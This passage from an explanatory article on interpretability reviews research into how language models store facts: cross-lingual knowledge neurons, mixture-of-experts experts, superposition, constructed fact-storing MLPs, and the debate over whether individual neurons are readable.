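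### Neurons shared between languages

Older research looked for neurons that support the same fact in several languages. Chen and colleagues called a knowledge neuron language-independent if their search found it for the same fact in both English and Chinese. Most of these neurons were in the last one or two layers of both BERT and GPT.

Entity cells are also the same across languages, but they are in early layers. This difference makes sense, because the search for entity cells measured activations at the entity's name, while the other search measured effects on the answer. The late neurons are harder to interpret as a shared store of facts, because in late layers the answer is usually a different word in each language. They might respond to the relation or to the type of answer. Comparing the English neurons for one country's capital with the Chinese neurons for another's would show how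 much of the overlap is specific to the fact.

Chen and colleagues tested the shared neurons by suppressing and amplifying them. For each operation, they divided the change in the right answer's probability by the change for an unrelated fact, then added the two ratios. Neurons that affected both facts equally would score 2.

| Neurons changed | English, BERT | English, GPT | Chinese, BERT | Chinese, GPT |
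|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other language's | 2.14 | 2.40 | 2.29 | 2.35 |
| Shared by both languages | 2.36 | 2.54 | 7.18 | 8.87 |
| Each language's in turn | 3.80 | 4.29 | 4.09 | 3.65 |

Chen and colleagues emphasise that the shared neurons worked much better in Chinese. In English, however, these neurons were barely selective, and changing each language's neurons in turn worked better.

In *One Mind, Many Tongues*, a follow-up from the same group, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2024) criticised the earlier search for covering only two languages and using only one prompt per fact in each. They built a set of 7,849 facts in seven languages, with over 170,000 prompts, and accounted for how much a neuron's score varied across wordings and languages. Many of the neurons they found were again in the last few layers, and changing them affected the model's recall of the fact in several languages.

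### Experts instead of neurons

Some newer models use a mixture-of-experts design, which replaces each large MLP with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Researchers can therefore look for experts as well as neurons. In *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) used the fact that a model may answer a question correctly in some languages but not in others.

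They asked GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-30B-A3B difficult questions in 12 to 42 languages. GLM-4.5-Air has 45 layers with 128 routed experts each and uses eight of those per token. For each question with mixed results, they identified experts in three steps:

1. They averaged each expert's router weight over all tokens of the prompt and answer, then subtracted its average for that language.
2. They left out the first and last few layers, as well as experts that many different questions relied on.
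3. They kept experts with clearly higher weights in the languages with correct answers, up to 25 per question.

They then stopped the router from choosing these experts, about 20 per question in GLM-4.5-Air and 17 in Qwen3, and asked the questions again. The table shows how many correct answers became wrong.

| Experts switched off | GLM-4.5-Air | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Those found for the question | 48.0% | 35.5% |
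| Those found for a different question | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| The same number at random | 5.0% | 4.4% |

The second row shows that the experts are fairly specific to the question. For 69 of 381 questions, GLM-4.5-Air could no longer answer correctly in any language. Translations were more useful than paraphrases for finding the experts. On one dataset's questions, the loss in GLM-4.5-Air was 50.1% with translations and 34.5% with English paraphrases, although there were 31 languages and only 11 paraphrases.

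However, the router weights include those for the tokens of the model's answer. In the languages with correct answers, those tokens are the right answer, so the method may select experts that process the answer's words. Switching off experts found for another random question doesn't rule this out, because that question usually has a different answer. A better control would be a question about another fact with the same answer, as Pike Place Market was in the toy network.

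Bandarkar and colleagues say that the experts matter for retrieving a fact but may not store it. Steering the router toward them did not produce more correct answers. Switching them off had much less effect when the model had answered correctly in more than 80% of languages, so the method works best for facts that the model recalls unreliably.

Experts are also much larger than neurons. Twenty experts in GLM-4.5-Air together have roughly 350 million weights, more than the entire model in which Geva and colleagues first studied keys and values. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) argues that an expert can be a meaningful unit despite its size, because its neurons respond to fewer unrelated things than neurons in an ordinary MLP do, and because the router sends it only certain kinds of input.

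The boundaries between experts don't match subject areas closely. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) identified the most important neurons for areas such as mathematics, medicine and code in six models. Two samples of text from the same area shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, compared with 15% to 24% for samples from different areas. But many experts contained neurons for several areas, so switching off a whole expert can remove a lot that is unrelated to the fact in question.

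Researchers also disagree about whether this design spreads facts more widely. In *Deconstructing Pre-training*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) disabled the highest-scoring 1% of MLP neurons in two models. Performance on 12 simple relations fell by 96.2% in OLMo-7B, which has ordinary MLPs, and by 35.5% in OLMoE, which has experts. They conclude that OLMoE spreads its knowledge more widely. But OLMoE uses only 8 of the 64 experts in a layer for each token, so many of the disabled neurons would have been inactive anyway. The two models also had different training data, and the drop in OLMo may partly reflect general damage to the model.

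The amount of backup varies among mixture-of-experts models as well. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) blocked the ten most important experts for geography questions in *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts*. A score based on the right answer's rank fell by 76% in OLMoE but by 43% in Qwen1.5-MoE. They attribute Qwen1.5-MoE's smaller drop to its greater depth and its shared experts, which process every token. The shared experts can't be a complete backup, because with only those experts active, the right answer was among the top ten words 3% of the time, compared with 85% for the full model.

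## Neurons, directions and layers as possible units of storage

If a model gives the same answer after an experimenter silences a neuron, the model may have a backup for that neuron, or the fact may never have been stored in a single neuron. A fact can be stored in a specific part of a weight matrix that doesn't correspond to any one neuron, and testing neurons one at a time would then miss it.

### Two ways to store 1,000 facts

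Suppose an MLP layer with 1,000 neurons stores 1,000 facts in $W_{proj}$, written $W$ below. As in ROME, the key $k_i$ for fact $i$ is the layer's whole middle vector and the value $v_i$ is its output. The matrix can then be a sum of value-key products:

$$W = \sum_i v_i k_i^\top$$

When the model produces key $k_i$, the layer's output is

$$W k_i = v_i\,(k_i \cdot k_i) + \sum_{t \neq i} v_t\,(k_t \cdot k_i)$$

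If all keys have length one and are at right angles to each other, the second term is zero and the output is exactly $v_i$.

Two very different sets of keys meet these conditions. In the first, each key is 1 at its own neuron and 0 everywhere else. In the second, every key uses all 1,000 neurons equally, with activations of about 0.032 or −0.032, and only the pattern of signs differs from fact to fact. (The gated MLPs of newer models allow negative activations.)

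| | One neuron per fact | Every neuron in every fact |
|---|---|---|
| Right value left after silencing one active neuron | 0% | 99.9% |
| Facts affected | 1 | 1,000 |
| Effect of subtracting $v_i k_i^\top$ from $W$ | Erases fact $i$ only | Erases fact $i$ only |

In the second arrangement, silencing a neuron removes a thousandth of every retrieved value and mixes in a thousandth of each wrong one. Even if an experimenter silenced a random half of the neurons, the right value would keep half its strength, while each wrong one would typically appear at less than 2%. This matrix still stores each fact as definitely as the first one does, but it stores the fact along a direction in the space of middle vectors that doesn't line up with any neuron.

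BERT fits neither extreme, since zeroing a fact's few knowledge neurons clearly lowered the right answer's probability but left most of it.

Like the neuron-by-neuron sum in the first section, this sum can be written for any matrix by taking any full set of perpendicular keys and setting $v_i = W k_i$. It describes stored facts only if the model produces those keys when it reads the subjects' names and the values lead to the right answers.

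### More facts than neurons

A layer with 1,000 neurons has room for only 1,000 perpendicular keys. It can store more facts if the keys are nearly perpendicular, but then the second term in the output is no longer zero, and each retrieved value includes some cross-talk from other facts.

This is a case of superposition, which *Fact Finding* (Nanda, Rajamanoharan et al., 2023) describes as a model representing more features than it has neurons or dimensions. The second arrangement above spreads facts over many neurons but isn't superposition, because it has exactly as many facts as neurons. Nanda and colleagues expected facts to be easy to compress this way because they are rarely needed at the same time. For example, a model never has to recall Michael Jordan's sport and Babe Ruth's at the same token.

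If each of $F$ facts can have any of $V$ answers, there are $V^F$ possible sets of facts, and telling them apart takes at least $F \log_2 V$ bits, however the facts are compressed. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, conclude that if each parameter holds a fixed number of bits, the number of parameters must grow at least in proportion to $F \log V$.

Giving each fact its own neuron uses far more weights than storing the fact seems to require. In GPT-2 XL, a neuron has 1,600 input weights and 1,600 output weights, but choosing one of about 50,000 tokens as the answer takes only 16 bits. Those 3,200 weights could probably help to store many other facts.

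### MLPs built to hold facts

*Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues at Stanford's Hazy Research group, November 2025) describes MLPs built to store facts at close to this limit. A gated encoder turns each key into a short code whose length grows only with $\log F$, and a linear decoder expands the code into the value. The number of parameters grows with $F \log F$.

The group's second construction, published in July 2026, is simpler and needs no training:

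1. Fill two input matrices, $A$ and $G$, with random numbers.
2. For each key, compute the middle vector $\phi(k_i) = (A k_i) \odot (G k_i)$, where $\odot$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry.
3. Set the output matrix to $B = \frac{1}{F}\sum_i v_i\,\phi(k_i)^\top$.

The last step is the sum of value-key products again. Garcia and colleagues count a fact as stored if the output has a larger dot product with the right value than with any other. When keys and values point evenly in all directions, the smallest lead of any right answer over a wrong one, in suitable units, is at least

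$$1 - C\sqrt{\frac{F \log F}{m d}}$$

for $m$ neurons, hidden states of length $d$ and some constant $C$. The subtracted term is the cross-talk. It depends on $md$, which is proportional to the number of weights, so capacity grows with the weights and not just with the neurons. In a layer the size of GPT-2 XL's, $md$ is about 10 million. If $C$ were 1, such a layer could hold roughly 750,000 facts, or more than 100 per neuron. Real embeddings are more clustered, which lowers the capacity.

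This MLP retrieves every fact correctly, but no single neuron holds a fact. Each neuron's input weights are random, so describing the inputs that activate it would reveal nothing about the facts stored in the layer, and its output weights mix the values of all the facts.

The best version of the construction needs 10 to 104 times fewer parameters than an earlier one by another group. But *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, a shorter account of the work by Garcia, Liu and colleagues, also reports that ordinarily trained MLPs are still 6 to 10 times more efficient. Training must therefore find a more efficient solution than this construction, and that solution could be organised differently.

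Dugan and colleagues tested the constructed MLPs inside a one-layer transformer on a synthetic recall task. They removed the residual connections, which would have let information bypass the MLP, and fixed some of the attention weights so that the model couldn't store facts in them. The model recalled over 99% of the facts. In a related test with trained MLPs, they replaced the whole MLP with one that held different facts, and the model gave the new answers without further training. Loss on other tokens changed by less than 3%.

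Swapping the MLP is a much clearer test of storage than a ROME edit, because it removes the old facts along with the old weights. However, the swap worked in a model designed to keep its facts in one layer, and ordinary models aren't restricted in this way.

The most relevant evidence about ordinary models is how their storage scales. Both Hazy Research papers cite experiments in which the number of parameters language models needed to store $F$ facts grew roughly as $F \log F$, and Garcia and colleagues argue that a model with separate neurons for each fact would scale worse. This is a good reason to doubt that most facts have their own neurons. It is still compatible with entity cells, because dedicated neurons for a few famous subjects would hardly affect the total number of parameters. Garcia and colleagues leave open how pretrained models store their facts.

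### A lookup that resisted explanation

Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to work out, neuron by neuron, how a real model stores facts. They studied a narrow task in which Pythia 2.8B completes prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" for 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football.

They first narrowed down where the lookup happens. Attention in layers 0 and 1 combines the parts of the name at its last token. MLP layers 2 to 6 then turn the name into a representation from which a linear classifier can read the sport, and later attention heads carry the sport to the end of the prompt. For two-token names, the five MLP layers could do the lookup without the attention layers around them. With a readout taken from one later attention head, the MLP layers gave the right sport for 86% of athletes in a filtered set.

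The lookup can't be linear. The input to the five layers is the sum of a vector for the first name and a vector for the surname. A linear function that gave high basketball scores to Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would also give a high score to "Michael Duncan" or "Tim Jordan". Some neurons must therefore respond to a combination of first name and surname.

The simplest idea was that individual neurons detect such combinations and directly output everything the model knows about the person. The third post in the Google DeepMind series describes three tests of this idea, and it failed all of them:

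- If each neuron worked directly from the name, the five layers wouldn't need each other's outputs. But blocking the paths between them made the model clearly worse, especially the paths from layer 2.
- The same neurons should matter for every fact about a person. For nine facts about Michael Jordan, the team replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in the right answer's log probability. The effects on different facts were almost uncorrelated, except for two facts whose answers were both years.
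- The neurons that feed the later attention heads should combine the two names themselves. The team measured how much more a neuron responds to the full name than its responses to the separate names would predict. Typically, only about 23% of this extra response arose in the neuron's own nonlinearity. The rest was already in its input, so earlier neurons had done much of the combining.

The second result is also evidence against an entity cell for Jordan in this model, because one neuron with a large effect on all nine facts would have produced clear correlations.

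A second idea, that early layers scramble each name into a nearly unique code that later layers look up, was partly right at best. The MLP layers did remove 60% to 70% of the linear structure in their outputs, as scrambling would. But a classifier could identify the sport more accurately after each supposed scrambling layer, and from the start the model processed known and unknown names differently.

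The team did find one neuron, in layer 5, with a fairly clear role. Its activation separates baseball players from other athletes with a score of 0.89, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Fixing the neuron at its average activation raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, which lowers the typical probability of the right answer from about 85% to 75%. The neuron is also active on unrelated text, such as "External" in the Wikipedia heading "External Links".

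The baseball neuron helps with many players, so it can't be where the model stores one player's sport. Its input weights also partly match its output weights, with a cosine similarity of 0.456. This suggests that, like neuron B in the toy network, part of its function is to strengthen a baseball signal that earlier layers produced.

Nanda and colleagues think there may be little more to explain. Knowing Tim Duncan's sport doesn't help with George Brett's, so a network that memorises both has no general rule to follow, and nothing pushes it to use steps a person could understand. They found small networks trained to memorise random labels just as hard to interpret. Their failure to explain the lookup shows that localising it to five layers can still leave open how the weights hold the facts, though they acknowledge it doesn't prove that no understandable steps exist.

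### The case for readable neurons

Researchers had already begun to move away from neurons. Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding, because many respond to seemingly unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image model responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Superposition was one proposed explanation, and many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders to separate the mixed concepts.

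Several recent studies have found neurons more useful than this suggests. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of components that Llama 3.1 8B needed to match a verb to its subject when every other component was set to its average activation. Earlier comparisons had used coordinates of the MLP's output. Using neurons instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller, probably because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which favors aligning concepts with individual neurons. With a better attribution method than integrated gradients, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly the full effect, similar to the number of components needed with sparse autoencoders.

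Choosing between "is" and "are" requires only the distinction between singular and plural, which applies to all nouns, so a small circuit for grammar is weak evidence of how many neurons a single fact uses. Their second case, questions that require the model to get from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, is closer to factual recall. They found small sets of neurons for the separate steps, and changing these neurons changed the answer. But a neuron that represents a state can be used for every city in that state, so it need not be specific to one fact.

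Ye and colleagues used eight measures in their comparison of neurons and sparse autoencoders, introduced in the first section. One measure penalises splitting a simple concept across several features. On it, neurons in Gemma-2-2B scored a perfect 0.000 and the autoencoder scored 0.087. Here too, a model with random weights did almost as well, scoring 0.007. They also found, more relevantly to storage, that keeping only the ten most active neurons in a middle layer explained just 16% of the variation in the layer's output in Gemma-2-2B and 24% in Llama 3.1 8B.

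The strongest claim comes from Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these halves had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. Cammarata warns that the figures depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job.

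The essay also rejects superposition as the explanation for the classic examples. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. Among the sceptics quoted in the same article, Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models.

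A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), provides more systematic evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. AI agents wrote short descriptions of neurons, and a second model used these to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage, compared with random text. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the selected experts to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

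That still leaves 320 of 4,096 neurons per layer for each token. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rose about twentyfold. So a prediction can depend on thousands of neurons, even if nearly every neuron has a clear description.

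### Readable neurons and stored facts

A neuron can have a readable meaning without holding any fact. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an example from layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One neuron promotes the word "John" when the prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and also when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its output is easy to describe without mentioning either fact.

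This neuron could work like B in the toy network, by strengthening an answer that earlier layers have already produced. Or its input weights may respond directly to both subjects, in which case it holds part of two unrelated facts. Comparing its input weights with the direction for "John", as the DeepMind team did for baseball, would help distinguish these two possibilities.

Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic looked at what neurons add to the hidden state as well as what activates them. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This removes much of the concern about neurons with several meanings, because such a neuron usually expresses only one of them in a given context. However, they usually had to switch off many neurons before the model got a fact wrong. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, and they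 conclude that facts are distributed across neurons but still readable.

This is compatible with the first part of this section, because a key can be a pattern of activation over neurons that each have a clear meaning. The name "John the Ripper" might activate neurons for passwords, software and hacking, all of which also respond to many other subjects. Only the combination is then specific to the fact, and the weights that produce it are spread over all of those neurons.

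A model that stores facts in combinations of neurons can also hold many more facts than it has neurons. There are about 41 billion ways to choose four neurons out of 1,000, although cross-talk would make most of them unusable together. If each fact counts as a feature, such a model is in superposition even though every neuron is readable. Cammarata's evidence about single neurons therefore can't settle whether models store facts in superposition.
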